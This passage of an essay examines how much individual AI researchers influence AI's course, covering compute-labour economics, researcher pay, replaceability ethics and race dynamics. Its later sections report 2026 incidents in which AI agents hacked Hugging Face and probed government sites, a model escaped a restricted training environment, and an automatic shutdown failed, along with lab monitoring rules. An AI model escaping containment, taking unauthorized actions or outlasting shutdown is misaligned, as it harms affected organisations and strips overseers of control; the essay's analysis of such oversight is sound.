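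The growth rates matter more. Google DeepMind's staff has grown by roughly a third a year, close to the example, but OpenAI and Anthropic have doubled or tripled theirs each year. At that pace, the marginal effect rises by only 7–42% a year if chips grow 3.3-fold annually, the rate *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites. The effect would fall if a lab hired faster than it added compute. However, the number of researchers is probably growing more slowly than total staff. Epoch AI studied job postings and found that the growth in openings was concentrated in technical roles that help clients use AI.

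Other results from the formula are discouraging for researchers. With *a* at 0.7, a researcher's marginal effect is only 30% of an equal share, because if she left, her colleagues would use her chips. One more person now adds 58% more output than before, but the lab's total output has roughly doubled, so the marginal effect has fallen from 0.030% to 0.023% of the total. An equal share has fallen by the same proportion.

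Which of these numbers should matter to her depends on her goal. If she wants to find a way to catch a model lying, she should care about how much she can find out, which more compute increases. If she wants to change the lab's priorities, she is competing with 1,299 colleagues who have gained as much as she has. Even with more compute, she makes discoveries no faster than before if the next one takes 58% more research than the last.

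### Can more chips replace researchers?

The Cobb–Douglas formula makes a strong assumption about how easily a lab can replace people with compute. Economists measure that ease with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a lab raises its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute.

In the Cobb–Douglas formula, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is exactly 1. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a lab can make up for a shortage of careful thinkers by running more trials. Below 1, they are complements, and neither is much use without enough of the other.

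The table repeats the example with other elasticities, for a lab that initially spends 70% of its research budget on compute. The middle column assumes that research depends on total compute, which grows 2.5-fold. The right column assumes that it depends on how many experiments the lab can run at close to the size of its flagship model. If the flagship also needs 2.5 times as much compute, the number of experiments doesn't change.

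| Elasticity of substitution | Change in marginal effect if total compute matters | Change if only near-flagship experiments matter |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 0% | 0% |
| 2.58 | +21% | −7% |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | +58% | −17% |
| 0.5 (complements) | +127% | −32% |

The more easily chips can replace people, the less a researcher gains from the growth of compute. If chips are a perfect substitute for people, she gains nothing, because the lab could get the same result by buying more chips. The right-hand column shows a worse case for her, in which the lab has more chips but can't run any more of the experiments that researchers need, and 30% more people want to run them.

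In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They gathered headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and estimates of training compute for 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. Then they looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

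Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers at 2.58, which would make them good substitutes. The estimate was high because compute had become much cheaper and labs had bought much more of it. But flagship models had also grown, so the cost of an experiment at close to flagship size had risen faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted those experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate dropped to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, hiring more researchers achieves nothing unless the lab can also run more large experiments.

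So the same data put the two inputs at opposite ends of the scale. The data are also poor. Labs don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu used a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every lab in every year. The number of near-flagship experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but outsiders can't check that either.

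Later work hasn't settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their earlier findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that compute for experiments could be a strong complement to research labour, but leaves this possibility out of its model. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses an argument based on other parts of the economy, such as manufacturing, where complements are common. Manufacturing seems a weak guide to AI research, though, because a good researcher can sometimes redesign an experiment to need a thousandth of the compute, while a machinist can't reduce machine time that much.

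Labs could find this out much more easily than outsiders can. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If the answers were about 23%, 62% and 100% faster, the Cobb–Douglas example would be close to the truth.

### Whose experiment gets dropped?

Compute may grow quickly from year to year, but a team's chip budget for the next few months is roughly fixed. In the example, a lab that hires 30% more researchers without buying any chips gets only 8% more output, and the effect of adding one more researcher falls by 17%.

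According to a reader's comment on the newsletter ChinaTalk, each research team has a compute budget set in advance and queues enough experiments to keep its chips busy nearly all the time. A new researcher therefore speeds up the work only if their ideas are better than the average colleague's. The comment is a weak source, but it fits what Greg Brockman said about the arguments over compute at OpenAI.

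The rule in the comment is probably too strict. Suppose ten researchers propose ten experiments each, and the team has chips for 50. An eleventh researcher, no better than the others, proposes ten more. If the team can't tell good proposals from bad ones, she adds nothing, because any experiment of hers that the team runs replaces one that was just as good on average.

Now suppose the team can rank proposals perfectly and the proposals' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Adding 10% more staff then raises the average quality of the 50 experiments it runs from 0.75 to about 0.77, a 3% improvement. Even an average researcher adds something, because a proposal of hers only has to be better than the weakest experiment that would otherwise have run.

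In practice, teams are somewhere in between, and a lab will sometimes drop an idea as important as the transformer because it looked ordinary in a small test. Researchers can also help without using any compute, for example by pointing out that a planned experiment can't answer the question it was designed for. This frees compute for another experiment, but the person who helped rarely gets credit for the result.

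When chips aren't scarce, a little human effort can achieve a lot. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and 1% of that is $41 million.

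Even if only one in a hundred improvements like those in the contest worked at Anthropic's scale, paying people to look for them would be a bargain. The comparison is optimistic, because labs have already found many of the easy savings, small improvements often overlap, and testing each idea on a large model would cost far more than the labour. Still, the gap between $250,000 and $41 million leaves a lot of room for these problems.

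### Stars and the typical researcher

The argument so far assumes that all researchers are equally good, but they aren't. If a few people make most of the difference, the average marginal effect could be large while the typical researcher's is small.

Suppose a fifth of the researchers produce four-fifths of the output, which is a rule of thumb and not based on data from AI labs. The top fifth then produce four times the average per person, and everyone else produces about a quarter of it. If compute per researcher rises equally for everyone, each person's marginal effect still grows by 58%, though most start from a low base. If the lab gives all its new chips to the top fifth, most researchers gain nothing.

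Frontier labs don't publish figures on who contributed what, so the evidence on how unequally researchers contribute is indirect. Much of it is insiders' guesses about how many people are needed. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist recalls hearing from an AI technologist that maybe 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The essay adds that the number has since grown. Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese report on the competition for AI staff, cites a recruiter's estimate that about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pretraining.

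Pay is very unequal too. Wallstreetcn reports that a few people on each model team at Chinese companies earn more than 100 million yuan (about $14 million) a year, at least 30 times the 2 to 3 million earned by ordinary algorithm researchers, the largest group. But *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) puts pay for elite specialists at up to 20 million yuan, which would make the ratio closer to 10 to 1. Neither figure measures contribution directly.

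These numbers are also partly circular. As Wallstreetcn explains, people learn to manage a training run on 10,000 chips by managing one, and only a few companies have the chips. Some of those 200 people must be exceptionally talented, but others may have been in the right job at the right time, and a colleague with the same access might have learned as much. This makes it less certain that everyone else was incapable of making a large difference.

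A different objection is that research is now too collective for individual stars to matter much. In *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) criticise the software industry's legend of the "10x engineer", who supposedly has ten times the impact of their peers. They cite a study of scientific publishing from 1900 to 2011 that found papers by larger teams consistently had greater impact. They conclude that building strong institutions is a better use of money than betting on individuals.

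This may be good advice for a university, but the study doesn't show that one more member makes much difference to a large team. If a paper by ten people gets twice as many citations as a paper by two, there are fewer citations per author. But collective work can also make individuals matter more. If a project needs five specialists and stops when any one of them leaves, each person's marginal effect is the whole project, whatever their share of the credit.

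In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They found that small teams produced more disruptive work, while large teams more often developed ideas that were already popular. They counted a paper as disruptive if later work tended to cite it without citing the earlier papers it had built on, which suggests that it had replaced them as a starting point. Most of the difference appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams, so it wasn't simply that original people prefer small groups.

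This is mildly discouraging for someone joining a large lab, who may be less likely to change a field's direction as one of 40 authors than as one of four. But a company with thousands of employees can still contain small teams, and how often a project is cited is only loosely related to how much it affects a commercial model. The study also doesn't account for how much computing power each team had, which is a serious gap for AI.

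### The price of a researcher

In the summer of 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called researchers at rival companies and startups and offered them very large pay packages. One of them was Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had recently helped found a startup, according to The Star's *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025). His offer reportedly reached $250 million over four years. Fortune (2025) reported that Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on large language models, received a package of more than $200 million. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) say in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* that some packages exceeded $1 billion.

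According to AI News, Zuckerberg told The Information that many of the reported details were inaccurate, but that every lab wanted the same small number of top researchers. Even if the true figures were half as large as reported, they would be hard to reconcile with the idea that only computing power matters and researchers are interchangeable.

Zuckerberg's reasons fit the production example well. He said, in remarks quoted by the technology writer Siegler, that a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on compute should do "whatever it takes" to get the 50 or 70 top researchers it needs. Seventy packages like Deitke's would cost $17.5 billion over four years. If those researchers made a few hundred billion dollars' worth of chips even 10% more productive, the gain would cover their pay.

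Zuckerberg also used access to chips to recruit AI researchers. According to Windows Central, he said that people joining other parts of Meta used to ask how large their responsibilities would be, while AI researchers wanted "the least number of people reporting to me and the most GPUs". He called having the most compute per researcher a strategic advantage. Palazzolo noted in *Zuckerberg Says His AI Will Solve ‘Simpler Things’ Than Its Rivals* that this implied a contrast with companies such as OpenAI, which are sometimes short of chips.

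In the formula, a researcher's marginal effect depends only on compute per researcher, *C*/*R*. With *a* at 0.7, a researcher who moves to a lab with twice as much compute per head can expect to add about 62% more. Zuckerberg was using chips to win researchers over, so his account of what they want isn't neutral. But he had talked to a lot of them and presumably noticed which arguments worked.

The pitch didn't stop people leaving Meta. The company hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to a count by People in AI cited in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* by the Chinese commentator 宁 (2026). A company-wide average may also be a poor guide to how many chips any given recruit could use.

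Investors also seem to think that a few people matter a great deal. When Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, announced in August 2026 that he was leaving with three other senior researchers, Alphabet's market value fell by more than a trillion yuan, or about $140 billion, during the day's trading. *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* (万, 2026) reports the fall and quotes Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, as saying that money and resources were easy to obtain and that keeping his team together was the company's greatest risk. Share prices move for many reasons, and Dean was not a typical researcher. Liang's remark is still striking, because his company has had to manage with far fewer chips than its American rivals.

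All this is good evidence that some researchers have a large marginal effect on their employers, but much weaker evidence that they affect how AI turns out. 宁 argues that buyers set these prices by estimating how much they would lose if a competitor got the person. On this view, people earn the premium for doing whichever job is currently the bottleneck, and they will lose it when the bottleneck moves, even if they are as capable as ever.

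Suppose two equally matched labs are competing for a market worth $2 billion, and the winner takes all of it. If a researcher joins one of them, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% and the other's falls to 45%. Her choice therefore changes each lab's chance by ten percentage points, so each should be willing to pay up to $200 million for her. If the two products are nearly the same, customers will hardly notice which lab she chose.

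Hiring often just moves people from one company to another. Nearly 70 technical specialists left Seed, the team that builds ByteDance's main AI models, over the past year, and roughly 30 of them went to its competitor Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews. The moves to Tencent did not change the number of engineers in China.

The moves still helped the industry, however. Wallstreetcn reports that companies are largely paying for "recipes", the knowledge of data mixtures, model sizes and training tricks that rivals gained through expensive failures. When someone who knows a recipe changes jobs, the new employer can avoid repeating those failures, and over time every lab gets better. An employee who moves can therefore affect the whole field, though mainly by spreading what a team already knew.

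Pay can also greatly understate someone's effect. A researcher who discovered a reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its users might publish it, and every lab could then use it for free. Her employer would get only a small part of the benefit, so it would have little commercial reason to offer her $250 million, even if her work affected how AI turns out more than that of the colleague who made the flagship model 5% cheaper to train.

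## Will AI take the same course whatever a researcher does?

A researcher worth $200 million to an employer may still have no effect on how AI turns out, if a competitor would have built much the same thing a few months later. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how someone at OpenAI who thinks AI could kill everyone might reason. She might think that OpenAI will probably build it anyway if she doesn't work there, and that Google will if OpenAI shuts down. Elon Musk gave a similar reason in June 2025 for no longer stalling on AI, saying "it's happening whether I do it or not". Some people at the labs say openly that a race to the bottom is inevitable, so they might as well have fun.

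People who believe AI's course is inevitable may mean that technology develops by its own logic, that rival companies would build the same systems, or that someone else would take their job. These claims need different evidence, and any one of them can be true when the others are false.

### Does technology follow its own logic?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society has to adapt to it. The best evidence for it is simultaneous invention. Newton and Leibniz worked out calculus independently. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed telephone designs at the US patent office on the same day. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in a 1922 article, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, and argued that once a society has the necessary knowledge, somebody is likely to make the invention.

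AI fits this pattern fairly well. Every well-funded lab could see from published scaling laws roughly what to do next. If the inventors of the transformer had all chosen other careers, someone else would probably have found a design that used GPUs about as well, though perhaps some years later.

But simultaneous invention only makes it likely that an invention would have happened without a particular inventor, and is poor evidence about how people will use it. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear reactors, while Germany, with the same scientific knowledge and similar wealth, closed its last three in 2023. Airlines flew passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003 and then stopped. Biologists had cloned sheep by 1996 and monkeys by 2018, yet nobody has credibly reported cloning a person. Lists of simultaneous inventions also leave out everything that people could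 have built but didn't.

A determinist can fairly reply that supersonic flight lost money and there is little demand for cloned people, whereas companies expect to make enormous sums from AI. But this argument now relies on competition between companies rather than on any logic in the technology itself.

### Would a rival build it anyway?

The argument that rivals would soon build the same thing anyway is strong if all that matters is when a capability arrives. Amodei wrote that the leading American labs are usually within a few months of one another and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

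Suppose one lab would reach a dangerous capability in month 12 and its nearest rival in month 15. If the leading lab closed, the capability would arrive three months later. A researcher who sped up the leading lab's work by a month would bring the date forward to month 11. If she did the same at the rival, the capability would still arrive in month 12, unless the leader noticed and hurried.

How a model is built matters as well as when it arrives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on which safeguards its developer installs and how well the developer tests them. A rival's model might arrive three months later with the same exam scores and none of those safeguards. Amodei also uses this argument to justify founding Anthropic,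 so he has a strong reason to believe it.

His argument runs into difficulty with misuse, because a would-be attacker can choose the least careful company. One lab's excellent safeguards may therefore achieve little until other labs copy them. Amodei thinks other labs do copy good practices. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures or examples, but if he is right, a few researchers applying for jobs can change a rival's behaviour, which the argument from inevitability treats as fixed.

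People mention China most often as the rival. According to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, researchers at AI companies now tell worried parents that China would otherwise do it first, but people didn't give this reason when OpenAI began. A reason adopted later can still be correct, but it is less likely to explain why someone took the job.

### Would someone else take the job?

Even if a lab's work matters, one employee's decision to leave might not, because the lab can hire a replacement. How much a departure matters depends on how employers and workers respond to changes in pay.

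When a researcher leaves the field, employers are one person short and bid up pay. Higher pay attracts some new people, and it also persuades some employers to manage with fewer. Let *s* be the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the work rises when pay goes up by 1%, and *d* the percentage by which the number employers want to hire falls. If there are *N* people in the field and pay rises by *x* percent, about *sNx*/100 people join and employers give up *dNx*/100 jobs. Pay stops rising when these two numbers add up to the one missing person:

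*sNx*/100 + *dNx*/100 = 1

Employment in the field has then fallen by the number of jobs that employers gave up, as a fraction of that one person:

fall in employment = *d* / (*s* + *d*)

If *s* and *d* are both 0.5, her departure shrinks the field by half a person. If talent is scarce and *s* is only 0.1, it shrinks the field by 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83 of a person, because hardly anyone new can do the work however much it pays. The claim that "someone else will do it" is therefore weaker for people with rare skills, who also have the most influence. It is also weaker in the short run, because training a researcher takes years. Over a decade, students respond to high pay and *s* rises.

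Scarcity isn't enough, though, because the result depends on *s* relative to *d*. An employer who takes Zuckerberg's "whatever it takes" literally has a *d* close to zero. The table adds this case and one in which a single lab hires from its competitors. The values are illustrative because good estimates for frontier researchers don't seem to exist.

| Situation | *s* | *d* | Fall in employment when one person withdraws |
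|---|---|---|---|
| Supply and demand equally responsive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Scarce talent | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Scarce talent, but employers pay almost anything | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| One lab that can hire from its rivals | 5 | 0.5 | 0.09 (at that lab) |

The last row may explain why researchers seem so replaceable to people inside a company. When a colleague leaves, someone new takes her job within a month, and the team carries on much as before. But the new person probably came from another lab, which now has a vacancy. The lab the colleague left has lost the equivalent of a tenth of a researcher, while the field may have lost 0.83 of one.

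The formula includes the number of people but not how good they are or what they care about. If a researcher who insists on careful testing leaves and her replacement doesn't insist on it, the lab can end up with a more dangerous model even though its staff is the same size. The formula also leaves out what the departing researcher does next, which may matter more than the vacancy.

The same reasoning applies to useful work. If one more person joins the field of AI safety, pay there falls a little or jobs become harder to get, and somebody else works in another field instead. With *s* and *d* both at 0.5, the field makes a net gain of half a person. Anyone who excuses harmful work by saying they are replaceable should apply the same discount to the credit they claim for useful work.

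### Is replaceability a moral excuse?

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. On their next raid, each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit can point out that nobody notices the loss of one bean. Glover answered that a bandit who does a hundredth of a noticeable harm to each of 100 people has done as much harm as one who steals a whole lunch.

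This is a good reply to the belief that one person's actions are insignificant, but it doesn't settle the case of a bandit whose cousin would have taken his place. The villagers would lose the same number of beans whether he went or not. Glover thought that people in such cases should consider side effects, including how one person's refusal influences others.

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), described five mistakes in "moral mathematics". One is to judge an act by the person's share of the total result. He imagined 100 miners trapped by rising water, whom four people can save by standing on a platform. By that measure, each rescuer saves 25 lives. But if a fifth person is ready to take one rescuer's place, and that rescuer could save ten other people alone elsewhere, the rescuer ought to go, because 110 people will then live instead of 100. For an AI researcher, the example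 is a reason to take replaceability seriously and look for useful work that nobody else is about to do.

Parfit also thought it was a mistake to consider only the effects of a single act. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither made a difference to whether he died. It would still be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Two labs that each build something dangerous because the other is about to are in much the same position.

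Someone who cares only about results may find this unsatisfying. It gives the researcher a reason to feel responsible, but if her refusal changes nothing, it doesn't make anybody safer. Parfit's warning against ignoring small chances is more useful to her. If her objection had one chance in a million of preventing a disaster that would kill eight billion people, it would save 8,000 lives on average. But nobody can tell a chance of one in a million from one in a billion, and the second would save only eight lives on average.

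Four years before Parfit's book, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in an article on the moral responsibility of public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to identify anyone who is responsible for the result. Thompson rejected putting all the blame on the person at the top. He also rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, which in practice tends to mean that nobody takes responsibility. He wanted to judge officials individually, by what they contributed and whether they did it knowingly and freely. He didn't think officials were cleared because someone else would have done the same thing. At a lab, this would mean that an engineer who deletes a failed safety test at her manager's request is responsible for doing so, even if another engineer would have agreed to do it.

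### How the belief can make itself true

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. In his best-known example, a bank run, a sound bank fails because its customers expect it to fail and all withdraw their money. The belief that AI's course is inevitable can work similarly. If each lab would slow down provided the others did, but none expects the others to, then none slows down.

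Suppose two equal labs each choose whether to race or slow down. Each lab's leader values the outcome at 3 if both slow down, 2 if they race while the other slows down, 1 if both race, and 0 if they slow down alone. If a leader thinks the other lab will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Slowing down is therefore better whenever *p* is above one half. Both leaders will race if each is sure the other will, and both will slow down if each is sure the other will, so either expectation proves correct when they share it.

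The result depends on the payoffs. If racing while the other lab slows down is worth 4 instead of 2, racing is worth 1 + 3*p*, which is always more than 3*p*. Both labs then race whatever they believe about each other, so more trust wouldn't help, and they would need a rule with penalties. Much of the disagreement about whether an AI race is inevitable is about which set of payoffs is more realistic. Public statements can't settle this, because a leader who secretly wanted to win would also call for everyone to slow down.

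In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, a reader called RogerDearnaley defended staying in the race. If a lab thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well when it builds the technology quickly, and 60% when somebody else does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. This assumes that stopping has no effect on the others. If a joint slowdown would raise the chance to 95%, stopping is worth it when the probability that rivals follow is above 57%, since 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.57 is about 0.80. That is a lot to expect of competitors. But a lab that pauses for a few weeks risks much less than one that drops out, so a much smaller chance of being followed could justify a pause.

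Besides beliefs, the law can be an obstacle. Amodei notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. Altman publicly agreed with him, which has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

### A train that can be steered but not stopped

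Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that nobody can stop AI by stepping in front of the train, but that people can steer it ten degrees away from where it was going. On this view, researchers can make a difference by working on safety or on how companies use AI, without having to ask whether AI development should continue at all.

Amodei has since moved some way towards supporting a slowdown. In June 2026, Anthropic came out in favour of making a slowdown or temporary pause in frontier AI possible, Semafor reported. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. He said this would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could not learn much about the dangers from such weak models, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. In November, he still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable",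 partly because authoritarian states might build it first, but he wanted to slow it enough to steer it safely.

The argument that people could also stop AI development rests on how few companies drive it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, points out that governments can detect and count large collections of chips and deny people access to them, and that very few firms make the chips. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. If training a frontier model takes 100,000 GPUs, nobody can do it secretly at home. The dependence on compute that makes researchers feel they have little influence therefore also makes the industry easier to control than most.

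This advantage may not last. The best guess in Epoch AI's review was that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,000 in two years. An agreement among a few companies could delay a dangerous capability, but preventing anyone from developing it would require monitoring more and more chips.

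Amodei's September plan has three steps. A company can take only one alone, by giving outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. The other two are limits agreed among companies in democratic countries and coordination with authoritarian governments. In September 2026, President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, but then said the US wouldn't be "putting on brakes", as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

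Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks Amodei gives up too early on stopping. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing. He therefore accepts the argument from rivals as a last resort, but wants governments to check whether it is true before acting on it.

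### What the labs stopped in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, the leading labs did several things that a strict believer in inevitability would have thought unlikely. After OpenAI's AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains. The company said the new security work had been very costly and caused delays, and that monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the compute used by the activities it covered.

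OpenAI's pause in September went further than the earlier one. It followed an incident on September 20, when an internal model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It also abandoned further training of the model involved and planned a fresh run, TechSpot reported.

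Anthropic at first argued that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might call for a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, it disclosed that it had stopped some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks after incidents involving its models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reports that product teams paused work on new features and that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy.

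Then, on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. This is the most interesting case because he said no incident had prompted it. Almost any chief executive might have paused something after a public hacking scandal, but a company that delays its next model without one is choosing to lose time to its rivals.

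These decisions are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI develops by its own logic, since people stopped parts of its development when they wanted to. But the decisions changed its overall course very little. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11, within weeks of the August pause, and that customers used it so heavily that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Lifland estimates, using a model, that Anthropic's six-week delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Most research at Anthropic continues during the delay.

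Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, a less dramatic measure that might matter more. Lifland estimates that if the company kept doing this as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These estimates come from a speculative model, but they are a reason not to judge a pause by its length.

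Outsiders also can't easily check how much a lab has given up. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Someone replied that if the delay were a sham, an employee would probably reveal it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down" (*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

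The pauses are weaker evidence about how rivals react to each other. Anthropic held back some training during the same summer as OpenAI, but it was responding to its own incidents, and no agreement connected the two decisions. Nobody knows what either company would have done if the other had paused for a year.

### Who can stop a training run?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for limits on superintelligence a few hours after Amodei announced the delay. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, joked that it was a pity nobody was in a position to do something about it. The joke is mostly fair, because the heads of these companies have the power, which ordinary researchers lack, to hold back a flagship model for weeks, and both have done so.

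Their power over the rest of the industry is much smaller. Altman discussed a joint voluntary pause with rivals at a staff meeting in September, but Siddiqui notes that agreement might be difficult to reach. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman accepted that a greater focus on safety would involve trade-offs. Fortune (2026) reported that his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favoured both voluntary steps and binding rules that might slow every company. A chief executive can contact a competitor directly, but one who doubts that rivals will follow otherwise has the same problem as the senior researcher who expects a competitor to release something just as good.

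Some employees have the authority to stop a run. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, its monitoring system pages safety, security and research staff about the most serious alerts. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity.

The September escape tested this arrangement. The system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, TechSpot reported. A colleague who had acted sooner would have made a real difference to how long the model kept running, even though by the usual reasoning that colleague was replaceable, since any competent person on the shift could have stopped it.

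This authority is narrow. Staff can stop a run that has set off an alarm, but if they merely think a run is a bad idea, they have to persuade the people in charge to stop it. According to Nolan, some people in the industry thought the summer's pauses were a direct result of a letter that more than 1,100 lab employees had signed. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) points out that Amodei's September essay appeared only days after an Anthropic employee resigned over safety. The timing suggests that employees may have had some influence, but the hacks are a more obvious explanation for the summer pauses, and Amodei himself gave the Hugging Face incident and the faster pace of AI progress as his reasons for writing.

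## What happens to people's sense of contribution in very large groups?

Employees who have the authority to stop a training run will use it only if they think the decision is up to them. Psychologists have long studied how being in a group affects people's sense of responsibility and how hard they work on a shared task. They studied students, fundraisers, nurses and lifeguards rather than staff at frontier labs. The closest comparison is sociologists' research on particle physicists, whose collaborations are about as large as an AI company. Most of the experiments also measured behaviour, such as how hard people pull on a rope, but a researcher can work hard without feeling that the work matters.

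### Pulling on a rope

In the 1880s, the French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann measured how hard men pulled on a rope. Alone, they averaged about 85 kilograms of force. In groups of seven they averaged 65 each, and in groups of 14 they averaged 61. Ringelmann attributed most of the loss to poor timing, because people rarely pull at exactly the same moment.

Alan Ingham and colleagues tested this explanation in 1974. They blindfolded volunteers and put them at the front of the rope, with assistants behind them who only pretended to pull. Only the volunteer was pulling, so timing couldn't matter. Volunteers who believed two others were helping still pulled about 15% less hard than they did alone. Five years later, Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins asked students to shout as loudly as they could. Students who thought five others were shouting with them made about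 three-quarters as much noise as they did alone. The psychologists called this "social loafing".

In the rope experiment, believing there were more than two helpers made little further difference. If that holds generally, most of the loss has already happened in a team of three, and a lab's later growth should matter much less. But the groups had no more than six people, so the result may not apply to labs of several thousand.

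Steven Karau and Kipling Williams combined the results of 78 studies in 1993. On average, people put in 0.44 standard deviations less effort in groups than alone, so a typical group member tried less hard than about two-thirds of people working alone. This loafing shrank or disappeared when someone could measure each person's work, when people cared about the task or the group, and when they thought they were contributing something nobody else would. People also worked harder if they expected their colleagues to do badly.

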